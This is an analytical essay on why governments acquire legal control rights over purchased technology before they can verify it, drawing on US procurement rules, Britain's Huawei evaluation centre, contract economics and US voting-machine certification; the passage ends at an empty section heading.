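# Why governments acquire control rights before they can verify what they bought

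## Having a right over a product and being able to check it

Governments depend on technology made by private companies, such as voting machines, encryption, telephone networks, weapons software and, lately, artificial intelligence models. To protect themselves and their citizens, they take legal powers over these products and their suppliers. They also try to find out whether the products work as promised. In several well-documented cases, governments gained the powers years before they were able to check the products, partly because they can create a power with just a vote or a signature but need people who know what to look for to check a product. It is unclear how common this delay is and how much harm it does.

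Two terms keep the matter straight. A control right is a legal power over a product or its supplier. Verification means establishing that a product has a stated property by evidence that does not rest on the supplier's word. Control rights come in seven kinds:

- Setting terms: a US contracting officer writes the ISO 9001 quality-management standard into a contract.
- Inspecting: a federal inspector tests parts in the contractor's factory during manufacture.
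- Rejecting: the buyer refuses goods that do not match the contract, and the supplier has to take them away.
- Suspending: an aviation regulator grounds an airliner until its maker fixes a fault.
- Altering: the buyer has the supplier correct a defective product at the supplier's expense.
- Excluding: Australia's government kept the Chinese equipment maker Huawei out of its National Broadband Network, as the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee noted in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013).
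- Compelling: a minister orders a telephone company to provide access to the source code of its network software.

A ministry could hold all seven rights and still be unable to verify a product. To do that, it needs assurance, meaning the standards, tests, assessors and records that give grounds for trusting a product.

### Inspection and acceptance in United States purchasing

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the rules for US federal purchasing, and its Part 46 covers quality assurance. In most fixed-price purchases of goods above a small-purchase threshold, the contracting officer must insert a standard clause, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996). The clause requires the contractor to run an inspection system acceptable to the government, keep the records, and offer only goods that it has inspected and found to conform. The government may also test the goods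 at any place and time, so far as practicable, but owes the contractor no duty to do so. If the goods fall short, the government may reject them or demand correction. If the contractor does not act promptly, the government may buy replacements at the contractor's expense or terminate the contract for default.

Most of these rights last only until acceptance, the buyer's formal act of taking a delivered product as meeting the contract. The clause makes acceptance final unless there was a latent defect, fraud, or a gross mistake amounting to fraud, or the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not have found. Where an exception applies, the government can still insist on free correction or replacement, or on repayment of a fair part of the price. But someone must first discover the defect and show that it existed at acceptance. The buyer also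 cannot put off the decision until it has learned how to test the product, because the clause requires a decision as promptly as practicable after delivery. Under the current rewrite of Part 46, published as *FAR Overhaul*, a late notice of rejection may in some cases count in law as acceptance.

Part 46 defines complex items as those whose quality is "not wholly visible in the end item", so the buyer must establish conformance progressively, through measurements and tests during manufacture and assembly. Software fits that description well. For commercial products, however, *FAR Overhaul* requires agencies to rely on the contractor's existing quality system instead of government testing before the goods arrive for acceptance, unless inspection during production is customary in that market.

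Officers can also accept goods without checking them. They may take a certificate of conformance, which is the contractor's own statement, in place of inspection at the factory if a defect would cause only small losses or the contractor has a good record. For reasons of economy or urgency, they may accept goods they know do not conform if technical staff advise that the goods are safe and will perform as needed. A warranty can let the government require corrections after acceptance, but warranties are optional and suppliers charge for them. When deciding whether to require one, an officer must consider, among other factors, how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance.

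The clause still had its old number in the March 2026 edition of the regulation, and the rewritten Part 46 also uses that number. The number could change when the regulation is revised. Agencies adopted the rewritten text in 2025 through temporary deviations, and in June 2026 the council in charge of the regulation issued the first four of twelve proposed rules that will together revise all of it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

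### Evidence, from weak to strong

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation: a supplier's own formal statement that it meets a requirement | That the supplier has committed itself and faces consequences for a false statement | Whether the statement is true |
| Conformance test: a test of whether a product follows a written standard | That the product met the standard in the cases tried | Whether the standard is sound, or how the product behaves in other cases |
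| Third-party assessment: a check by a body that is neither the supplier nor the buyer | What someone with less reason to flatter the product found | Anything outside the scope that the assessor agreed to |
| Examination of code and design | How the product works inside, including faults that no test happened to trigger | Whether the copy under examination is the copy in use |
| Checking of results in use | What the product did after deployment | What it will do in conditions that have not yet arisen |

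The order roughly reflects how little each kind of evidence depends on the supplier's word and how close it comes to the product people use. The kinds overlap, since a third party may run a conformance test or read code. For AI models, the usual check is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Its strength depends on who runs it and which version of the model they test.

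The ranking of evidence changes most for security. Results in use are excellent evidence that a vote count was right, if paper ballots exist to recount, but poor evidence that a telephone exchange has no hidden weakness. An exchange with such a weakness carries calls normally until somebody exploits it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses threats for the government, warned that an attack through Huawei equipment "would be very difficult to detect or prevent". Examining the code and design gives the strongest evidence available about security, but only if the examiners have the right code.

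### Dating the verification lag

The verification lag is the time between when a control right takes effect and when its holder can check what the right covers. The start date is usually easy to find. It is the day a contract or statute comes into force, not the day a policy is announced.

The lag closes on the date of the first check that produces an answer about the product as delivered. Opening a laboratory or getting a supplier's agreement to hand over documents does not close it. A finding that the product fails counts, because the buyer has still verified something. One product may have several lags, since the holder may learn to check one property years before another. A figure for the lag therefore means little without the right, the property and the range of products it refers to. Sometimes there is no closing date. Under a pre-adoption gate, a rule that forbids purchase, sale or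 use until specified evidence exists, the lag should be zero or less.

### Huawei equipment in British networks

In 2003 BT, the privatised company that runs much of Britain's telephone network, began a £10 billion upgrade and told government officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of it. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell any minister until 2006, and BT began deploying the equipment in January 2007.

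When the Intelligence and Security Committee asked why, the Cabinet Office first answered that the government had had no means of blocking the deal. It later conceded that the Telecommunications Act 1984 did provide powers to do so, including powers to restrict operators to approved products and to require access to source code. Officials had known this but had judged the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using the powers too serious. The government would also have had to compensate BT. The committee concluded that the powers existed but were "ineffective". The contract was BT's, so any inspection rights in it belonged to BT and not to the state.

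The government gained a practical way to inspect the equipment in November 2010, when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement between Huawei and the government. Its staff held high-level British security clearance but worked for Huawei. The committee doubted that they could be independent, and in response the UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) reviewed the arrangement. The adviser, Kim Darroch, decided to leave the staff on Huawei's payroll because the centre needed complete access to products, code and engineers to do its job, and outsiders would have been restricted by Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. He instead recommended an oversight board chaired by a senior official of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, and the board began work in 2014.

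Perhaps no foreign supplier has given a government more access than this. For a while the result looked reassuring. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board advised that the centre had done its part in assuring that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated".

Two years later it was no longer content, because the reviewers in Banbury might have been studying a different program from the one the network ran. They read source code, which programmers write, while the network ran binaries, the machine instructions that compilers and other build tools produce from source code. To rule out a mismatch, the reviewers had to build the source code themselves and get a binary equivalent to the one Huawei had released, a result known as binary equivalence.

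According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code. When the company delivered all of the code again in 2017, every new package contained more code than before. Huawei's developers also could not repeatably build a product to a consistent binary. After much effort on four pilot products, they could build one repeatably, but no British operator had installed it yet. The board therefore offered "only limited assurance", citing the lack of traceability from the source code to the software that operators used. It was also concerned because some security-critical software from another supplier would lose its existing support in 2020, often before the Huawei products containing it reached the end of their lives.

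By the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the matching work had, if anything, regressed. No operator could deploy the one repeatable build, because it depended on versions of other software that the British networks could not accommodate. The centre traced the trouble to Huawei's build process. The build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the out-of-date tools did not reliably give the same output from the same input. The board still could not be confident that the code under review was "precisely that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks".

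In 2019 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advised the board, based its advice on "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering as well as on the mismatch. In the software of a 4G base station, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions went to unsafe versions. In places Huawei's programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it invoked an unsafe one, which would mislead anyone who read the source code and trusted the names. The board said explicitly that a match between source and binary would not assure quality or security. With a perfect match, the reviewers would have known that they were reading the right program, but they would still have had to judge how well made and secure it was.

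The most convincing check in these reports took a day. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components, along with some evidence it had selected to show that its staff followed the process. The NCSC's team then chose its own test and had queries about one component, the encryption library OpenSSL, run on Huawei's live development database. The queries found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, some of them unsupported and with known vulnerabilities.

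Ernst & Young's yearly audit found no major concerns about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and there is no reason to doubt that finding. But the HCSEC Oversight Board had agreed with the auditors that they would not assess the quality of the technical testing, so a clean audit was compatible with everything the engineers were finding.

Huawei (2019) responded that the 2019 report confirmed the absence of backdoors, and that opening its source code to authorities made its security verifiable. The first claim overstates the finding, which was that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had identified came from Chinese state interference. The second omits that the centre had been unable to match the source code to the software running on Huawei's equipment. Access to the code was still useful, because without it nobody outside Huawei would have known about this problem.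 In 2018 the centre also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, and the NCSC regarded the discovery of the problems as a sign that the arrangement was working.

In 2019, the centre verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *annual report 2020* (2020). It had held the right to examine Huawei's code since November 2010, so about nine years passed before it could confirm, for those eight builds only, that it had the right code. The NCSC described the matching as a bespoke project that it did not expect to be sustainable. The board still gave limited assurance on the broader question of whether the engineering was sound, and its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded no overall improvement during 2020.

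The right to exclude a vendor, by contrast, came after much of the checking. In July 2020, after the United States tightened its trade restrictions on Huawei, the NCSC feared that it and the centre could not provide sufficient assurance for some products, and it advised operators to stop buying them. The government announced that Huawei equipment would leave Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The bill to give the state dedicated powers over such vendors was still before Parliament when the board reported in June 2021, and by then British officials had been documenting the defects in Huawei's products for years.

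## Why legal rights come sooner and cheaper than technical knowledge

Britain's government had legal powers over telephone equipment decades before its specialists could confirm, even for a few builds, that they were reading the right Huawei code. Part of the reason is cost. One clause in a statute can cover every telephone exchange in the country, including models not yet designed. An engineer who examines an exchange learns about one version of one product, and the next software update makes some of that knowledge outdated. Economists and political scientists have developed several theories relevant to this difference, mostly while explaining other things, such as why companies merge or borrow. The theories do not all predict the same order of events.

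### Contracts that leave things out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked what a firm gains by buying its supplier instead of signing a contract with it. A contract can grant specific rights, but listing every right that might matter in every circumstance would cost too much. Somebody therefore has to hold the residual rights, meaning the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book and then wants a second print run that the contract doesn't cover, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

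In their model, the parties first settle who will have control, because they cannot yet describe the decisions ahead of them. Later, once circumstances are clear, they decide or renegotiate. Rights come before knowledge because a buyer who knew at the start exactly what to ask for could write it into the contract and would have less need of a general power. That fits the broad, vague powers over new technology that governments tend to acquire.

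Grossman and Hart's model does not explain why technical knowledge takes years to arrive after a government acquires control rights. In the model, both managers see everything relevant, at no cost, once it has happened, but they have difficulty proving it to a court, or making it "verifiable" in the language of this tradition. Grossman and Hart also assume that ownership by itself makes nothing new observable, since a firm could run the same audits on a separate company as on a subsidiary. On that assumption, acquiring a right over a product gives a government no new knowledge of it. The costs that matter for the verification lag are those of measurement and enforcement. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises this line of theory for assuming perfect enforcement of residual rights when both activities cost money.

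Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied the same approach to public services. They note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, so their argument also applies to statutes. In their model, a contractor puts effort *e* into cutting costs. The effort saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, and the contract is too vague for the drop in quality to breach it. Because the contractor does not bear the loss of quality, it keeps going until one more dollar of effort saves a dollar, where *c′(e)* = 1. Society would want it to stop earlier, where *c′(e)* − *b′(e)* = 1.

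Their main case is private prisons. The contract for an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, specified the types of workers that the operator, Esmor, was to hire, but it still allowed Esmor to hire guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. Esmor also broke the contract's terms on training. Federal immigration officials worked on the premises, but Esmor told its guards not to share information with them, and the agency did not do all it could to enforce the contract. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The agency had contractual rights and staff in the building, so a lack of information was only part of its problem.

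Hart and colleagues are more hopeful about weapons, because they think a government can largely protect quality by setting well-specified performance requirements. That may be true of a rifle, but it depends on somebody being able to test the performance, which they assume.

### Holding authority without information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their interests are not too far apart, she will approve what he proposes for fear of picking something worse. An agency that can reject a product but cannot test it is in much the same position, so when it approves the product, the supplier has in effect made the decision.

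In this model, a contract first allocates formal authority. Both sides then gather information, the side without authority reports some of what it has learned, and the side with authority decides. How hard the boss tries to learn depends on what being informed is worth to her, which is (1 − *αe*)*B*. Here *B* is her stake, *e* is the probability that the subordinate is informed, and *α* is the share of *B* that she can expect from the project he prefers. If *B* is $100 million and *e* is 1, being informed is worth $10 million to her when *α* is 0.9 and $70 million when it is 0.3. A buyer who trusts the supplier therefore has less reason to investigate. The boss in the model knows *α*, but a real agency has to guess it, and a wrong guess may go uncorrected until the agency investigates.

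Other results suggest that governments may acquire control rights long before they gain technical knowledge. A boss with many activities to supervise learns less about each. She investigates only briefly if a product will soon be obsolete, and not at all if she has enough trust. When several principals share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others.

However, a boss puts more effort into learning when she holds formal authority than when she has given it up, because information is more useful to someone who can act on it. The right should therefore shorten the lag. But Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the boss's will withhold information that would make her investigation easier, because she may overrule him once she is informed. Esmor's instruction to its guards seems to be an example. Acquiring a right can therefore make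 a government more eager to learn and its supplier less willing to help, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### Checks that wait for bad news

A lender cannot see a firm's profits without paying for an audit. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) shows that if audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract has the firm pay a set sum, without an audit, whenever profits are high enough. Otherwise, the firm declares bankruptcy and the lender audits. Insurance with a deductible works the same way, because small losses are not worth the cost of verifying.

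On this account, the right to check comes before any check, and in most cases the check never happens, which is efficient. A long lag is therefore not necessarily a sign of failure. But Townsend's lender can buy an audit that reveals the truth without error, and most governments facing new software cannot. In his model, the firm in trouble requests the audit itself, because paying the full sum would cost it more. A seller of defective software gains nothing by reporting the defect, so the government receives no report that would trigger a check. Townsend also found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, and these suit governments better because they do not depend on the seller reporting a problem. His model does not deal with the timing of observation, so what it implies about order comes from its set-up and is weaker evidence than a derived result.

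*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. Car repair is a typical credence good, because the driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the 1973 argument that sellers have a persistent tendency to prescribe more than the customer needs, because they have expertise the customer lacks and it is cheaper to buy the diagnosis and the repair together.

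Sellers seem to act differently when buyers know more. Chiu and Karni cite evidence from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had about a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. Competition is a less dependable remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, studied when competition removes fraud, and one condition is that customers can verify the service they received.

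For ordinary goods, the lag ends as the buyer uses the product. For credence goods, it ends only when the buyer gets expertise from somewhere other than the seller, and it may never end. The security of a telephone exchange is a credence property in this sense. The theory fits imperfectly because it is mainly about sellers who supply too much, while a government buying technology more often fears getting too little. If anything, the government is worse off than the customer in Chiu and Karni's model, who refuses to pay unless the repair works, because no buyer can refuse to pay over a weakness that has not shown itself.

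Legislators have their own reasons to wait. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which is costly. With "fire alarms", as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, it sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to do the monitoring, for instance by giving them access to information. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that answering an alarm also lets a committee look good to the people who raised it.

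If legislators treat technology in the same way, they will create powers and complaint channels immediately and start checking after the first complaint. That is reasonable where the people harmed can see the harm, but nobody complains about a hidden flaw. Alexander (2026) finds in a model that judging officials by results alone can make them work harder when they share the administration's politics, but this also requires results that somebody can observe.

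Researchers disagree about how strongly legislators prefer to wait. MacDonald and McGrath say that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concludes from new data that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. All of this work concerns the oversight of agencies, and a committee that holds many hearings about an agency may still know nothing about the software the agency buys.

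### What a laboratory costs an agency

Suppose a laboratory for testing a certain kind of system costs $60 million to build, and each test costs $0.2 million. One system in five has a defect, and an undetected defect costs the agency $5 million. The tests find 80% of defects, which the sellers then repair at their own expense. Testing a system therefore avoids an expected loss of 20% × 80% × $5 million, or $0.8 million. After the cost of the test, the gain is $0.6 million per system, so the laboratory breaks even at 100 systems.

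An agency that buys 40 systems would gain $24 million from testing them, but would lose $36 million overall if it built the laboratory itself. Ten such agencies sharing one laboratory would gain $240 million from testing 400 systems, or $180 million after paying for the laboratory. If each built its own, they would lose $360 million in total.

A contract clause costs about the same whether the agency buys one system or 400, so the agency can sensibly take the right with its first purchase and leave testing until it buys more or others join in. Although this delay makes sense for each agency, it wastes money for the government as a whole.

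Sharing the cost is harder than it looks because each agency can gain more by letting the others pay. With equal shares, each agency pays $6 million and comes out $18 million ahead. An agency that lets the other nine pay comes out $24 million ahead, provided the laboratory will still test its systems for the price of a test. Aghion and Tirole describe this free riding among principals with a common interest, and a finance ministry may have to end it by making every agency contribute.

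The break-even point also depends heavily on the assumptions. If an undetected defect costs $20 million, it falls to 20 systems and the small agency should build the laboratory by itself. If the public bears half of the original $5 million and the agency counts only its own half, the break-even point rises to 300. If only one system in twenty is defective, the expected saving equals the cost of the test, and no number of purchases will pay for the building. Nobody knows the defect rate before testing starts, so an agency that believes it is one in twenty will not build the laboratory, and will not find out if the rate is really one in five. The agency can estimate the rate cheaply by testing a small sample in somebody else's laboratory, where one exists.

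### When an unchecked right still deters

An agency's legal rights may make suppliers behave better even if it has no laboratory. A supplier that cares only about money complies when the probability of detection times the penalty is at least what it would save by cheating. If cheating saves $1 million, a 2 per cent chance of detection requires a penalty of $50 million, while a 50 per cent chance requires only $2 million.

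A large enough penalty can in principle substitute for the ability to check, but penalties have limits. If an agency can at most take back the $10 million it paid, the chance of detection has to reach 10 per cent to deter a breach. The agency must also be willing to act on what it finds. If it would impose the penalty in only half of the cases it detects, the required penalty doubles from $50 million to $100 million. A supplier that has watched an agency tolerate open breaches, as the immigration service did with Esmor, will discount the threat heavily.

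A right also deters more the longer it lasts. A 2 per cent chance of detection in each of ten years adds up to about 18 per cent, which reduces the penalty needed for deterrence from $50 million to about $5.5 million. Early acceptance weakens this effect, although the exceptions for fraud and latent defects preserve some of it.

The calculation also assumes that the supplier knows it is cheating. Much of what the British specialists found in Huawei's software was poor engineering. A penalty gives a supplier a reason to look for its own mistakes, but doesn't help if it lacks the skill to find them. A supplier can also cut quality without breaching the contract, and then it faces no penalty even if the government notices. When the government can't verify compliance, a legal right is most effective at deterring a supplier with a lot to lose from deliberately breaking a clear rule.

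### Reasons to take the right first

Some evidence exists only inside the supplier's premises, and a supplier with something to hide will not volunteer it. Grossman and Hart note in a footnote that the right to audit may itself be a residual right, in which case what a party can learn depends on what it controls, and the right has to come first. But a buyer with bargaining power can often get access as a condition of sale, and Britain got access to Huawei's code through an arrangement with the company rather than through a statutory power to require it. The argument for acquiring rights early is therefore strongest for rights to inspect and compel a supplier that would otherwise refuse, and it does not justify rushing technical requirements that nobody can yet test.

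Assessors also need customers. Few people will spend years learning to test a product if nobody is required to have it tested, and the shared laboratory in the example is financially viable only if most of the ten agencies use it. A rule that makes testing compulsory can create this demand, but it has to require third-party assessment, since allowing self-attestation mostly creates demand for paperwork. It also has to leave time for assessors to train. If the deadline comes too early, the agency has to stop buying or drop the requirement, a choice that arose in different forms with American voting machines and with defence contractors' security. Even a well-timed rule can produce poor assessors, because suppliers who choose and pay their own will look for lenient ones. If the government cannot judge the assessments, they are another credence good.

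Political timing is another reason to acquire legal rights early. After a scandal or an attack, legislators may pass in weeks a law they had ignored for years, and if they wait for the engineers, the votes may be gone. Acting quickly makes sense when the chance is unlikely to return and the law lets an agency write the technical standards later. However, political interest in funding laboratories also fades, so a legislature that takes a right in a crisis would do well to fund the checking in the same vote. Hurried laws may also fund purchases, leaving the government with a large stock of the product before anyone has examined it.

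Finally, a right taken early lets a government act on what it learns later. In an extreme example from Hart and colleagues, a government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, whereas with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. In a milder version from Aghion and Tirole, the principal lets a project go ahead but keeps the power to stop it at a cost, which she uses only if the loss from continuing is larger than that cost.

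The option to stop loses value as stopping becomes more expensive. If a defect costs an agency $5 million and removing the installed system costs $7 million, the agency will leave the system in place even after finding the defect. The prospect of compensating BT helped keep British officials from using their powers. A government can preserve the option's value by limiting how much it installs until it has the result of the first check. Acquiring control also has a drawback from the start, because in Grossman and Hart's model a party that gives up control has less reason to invest in the relationship.

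## Voting machines: purchase deadlines that fell before testing existed

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, the US Congress paid states to replace old voting machines by a fixed date. Much of the country had new machines before the first federal testing programme had certified any. The old equipment had faults. In some Florida counties that used punch cards, officials examined half-punched holes to decide what the voter had meant. Lever machines elsewhere could jam, and they left no paper record from which to reconstruct the lost votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA)* (2026).

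### How the Help America Vote Act worked

The Help America Vote Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 29 October 2002, offered a grant to states that had used punch cards or lever machines in 2000. A state that took the grant had to replace all of them in time for the 2004 elections or repay part of the money. Larger grants helped states meet new requirements for every voting system used in federal elections from 1 January 2006. Voters had to be able to check and correct their choices, and each polling place needed at least one machine that disabled voters could use privately. Each system also had to produce a permanent paper record that officials could audit by hand. In the budgets for 2003 and 2004, Congress appropriated almost $3 billion for these grants and a more general one.

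The federal government's control right let it set terms, and the Justice Department could sue a state that did not meet them. States still decided whether to approve or reject a particular machine.

The requirement for a paper record was weaker than it looked, because the record did not have to be shown to voters. A direct-recording electronic machine (DRE), which stores votes in its memory, could comply by printing them after the polls closed. If it had recorded a vote wrongly, the printout would repeat the error.

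The Act assigned testing to a new agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which was to write guidelines, accredit laboratories and certify voting systems. Congress had argued over whether the agency should be able to issue regulations, and settled on a body that mainly gives support. The EAC has four members, can act only if three agree, and may not impose any requirement on a state (Leary and Reagan 2012, *The Help America Vote Act*). Its guidelines and certificates are voluntary unless state law requires them.

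Congress funded voting machines sooner than it funded research and pilot programmes. The Act authorised $20 million in 2003 for research on better voting technology and $10 million for pilot programmes. Neither received any money until the 2009 budget, which provided a combined $6 million.

### The order of events

- January 2004: the EAC began operations, according to GAO's *Elections* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. Under the Act, its guidance on the new voting-system requirements was due on the first day of that month.
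- November 2004: the general election came, and with it the end of the original period for replacing punch cards and lever machines. States with good cause could get a waiver until the 2006 elections. Congress later moved the limit to the March 2008 primaries and then to the 2010 general election.
- September 2005: GAO warned that the unfinished federal work on standards and laboratories was unlikely to have a significant effect on the 2006 elections, as IT World Canada reported.
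- December 2005: the EAC adopted its first guidelines. Most sections were virtually identical to standards from 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, because the drafters wanted a version that could be used in preparing for 2006. They did rewrite the sections on security, usability and accessibility.
- 1 January 2006: the Act's requirements for voting systems took effect.
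- January 2007: the federal certification programme started, a month after the commissioners approved it, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Certification History*.
- February 2007: the EAC accredited its first two laboratories, as reported in Route Fifty's *First labs get federal OK to certify voting equipment* (2007).
- 6 February 2009: the EAC certified its first system, a DRE system from the small manufacturer MicroVote, as announced in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Certifies MicroVote EMS 4.0 Voting System* (2009).

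The waivers extended the deadline for removing punch cards and lever machines, but not the deadline for meeting the January 2006 requirements. A county could keep its punch cards and use an education programme to satisfy the rule on warning voters about overvotes (votes for too many candidates). But it still had to put an accessible machine in every polling place by 2006, a year before the certification programme started.

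By then most of the buying was over. The consultancy Election Data Services estimated in early 2006 that about a third of registered voters would have different equipment that year than in 2004. Between 2000 and 2006, the share of registered voters in places that used DREs rose from about one in eight to nearly two in five, while the share in places that used punch cards fell from almost a third to less than one in a hundred. GAO reported in 2008 that the mix of systems in that year's general election was not expected to differ substantially from the mix in 2006.

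The federal verification lag was three years and one month if counted from January 2006, and nearly six years if counted from the first grants in 2003, whose terms already bound the states that accepted them. Both periods end with a conformance test of a single product.

### Laboratories that the makers chose and paid

Some testing existed before the Act. The Federal Election Commission had issued voluntary standards in 1990 and 2002, and an association of state election directors ran a programme without federal money to qualify systems against them. Manufacturers chose and paid a laboratory from the association's short list. The reports were confidential, so a county that bought a qualified machine usually could not see what the laboratory had done.

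One laboratory, Ciber, had tested the software of most of the country's electronic voting systems. When the EAC began interim accreditation in 2006, federal assessors found that Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it had carried out all the required tests. The EAC withheld accreditation that summer, which stopped Ciber from approving new systems, but did not announce the decision. The *New York Times* revealed it in January 2007, after the midterm elections. Nobody could rely on Ciber's earlier approvals without the missing records, though their absence does not prove that the machines were faulty.

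New York State was slower to buy than the other states, partly because its legislature was deadlocked. Its consultants had also criticised Ciber's plans for testing the state's machines. The Justice Department sued New York on 1 March 2006 over its voting systems and its voter registration list, and three weeks later a judge ordered the state to submit a compliance plan. New York kept using lever machines while it tested their replacements, and moved to scanned paper ballots statewide in 2010. The federal government could enforce the purchase deadline in court when it had no certified machine to recommend.

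Makers still pay the laboratories under the 2007 programme. Testing a new system now costs its maker about $1 million, according to an EAC report that Hovland (2026), then a commissioner, submitted with his testimony to Congress. Under the programme's new supervision, the National Institute of Standards and Technology assesses each laboratory, and the EAC approves the test plan before work starts, reviews the laboratory's report afterwards and publishes the results.

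Supervision did not solve the problem at once. GAO concluded in *Elections* (2008) that the accreditation programmes needed to be better defined, although another GAO review that year found that the EAC's approach to testing followed a range of recognised practices. The EAC suspended SysTest, one of its first two laboratories, in October 2008. By the time MicroVote's system passed, after 17 months of evaluation, two of the four accredited laboratories had run into problems, according to Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009). This at least suggests that the assessors were willing to find fault, and there had been little sign of that under the old system.

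### What California and Ohio found in 2007

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that the state had already approved, rather than wait for the federal programme. The computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner led the study, known as the Top-to-Bottom Review. Some teams read the source code and the makers' documents, "red teams" attacked working machines, and another group tested the machines with disabled voters.

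The red teams got past the security of all three systems in a few weeks. The reviewers described ways to alter recorded votes, and in some cases malicious software could spread from one machine to the county's central computer and from there to other machines. In accessibility tests, each system had some features for disabled voters, but none fully met the legal requirements, even though accessibility had been a main reason for buying DREs.

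Bowen had to act fast, because under California law a withdrawal of approval could not affect an election within six months, and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008. On 3 August 2007 she withdrew approval from all three systems and then reapproved them with conditions. Each polling place could use only one Diebold or Sequoia DRE, mainly for disabled voters, and officials had to count all the paper records from those machines by hand. Hart's machines could stay in wider use with extra safeguards.

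Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study, EVEREST, for about $1.9 million. Academic teams led from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Santa Barbara worked alongside commercial testers, with access to machines and source code from Hart, Diebold's renamed voting business Premier, and Election Systems & Software, the country's largest voting machine maker. In December 2007 they reported serious security failures in all three companies' systems. Brunner recommended that the state replace its DREs with scanned paper ballots. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, did so for the March 2008 primary, but the legislature did not pay for a statewide change, and most counties still used DREs that November.

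Makers and many local officials objected that the testers had worked in laboratories, with access to source code and without the seals, locks and poll workers of a real election. This is a fair point about how likely an attack was, but a weaker reply to the finding that one compromised machine could infect others, since an insider might need only brief access to one machine. Neither review showed that anyone had changed a result in this way, and neither was designed to. On machines without paper records, an altered result could be very hard to detect.

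The two reviews also suggest that verification came late because no official both wanted it and could make the manufacturers hand over their code. The skills existed in 2002. Each review took months, and Ohio's cost less than a thousandth of what Congress had appropriated for the grants. Showing that a system is sound does take longer than finding a flaw, and testing one Hart system against the latest guidelines took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory work. Still, a review on Ohio's scale seems to have been feasible before the 2004 deadline, and it would probably have deterred some states from buying DREs.

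### The case for buying early

Waiting would also have left more votes uncounted. Researchers measure this with the residual vote, the share of ballots with no counted vote for president, because the voter skipped the contest, marked too many candidates or used a machine that failed to record the choice. The political scientist Charles Stewart found that the national rate fell from about 1.9 per cent in 2000 to about 1.1 per cent in 2004, or roughly a million more votes counted among some 122 million voters. He attributed a good part of the improvement to new equipment, although rates also fell in places that had kept their old machines, perhaps because voters and officials took more care after Florida.

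If Congress had made states wait until the first federal certificate was issued in 2009, places with punch cards would have kept losing votes in three more national elections. The old machines had not been through a federal test either, and their faults were known. By this reasoning, the Act was a sensible response to a visible problem, and I would accept that argument for the punch cards.

The argument is weaker for DREs without paper. Polling-place scanners also warn voters about overvotes, and they leave ballots that officials can check later by hand-counting a random sample. A county could have had most of the benefit by using scanners and one accessible machine in each polling place. In Sarasota County, Florida, about 18,000 ballots cast on DREs in 2006 had no vote in a race for Congress that was decided by 369 votes. GAO's tests found no fault in the machines, and a confusing screen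 layout is the most likely cause, but there were no paper ballots to confirm it.

Anyone can calculate a residual vote rate from published totals, without a laboratory or access to source code. The Act did best on this easily observed measure and worst on security, which was hard to observe in use.

### Why the machines stayed

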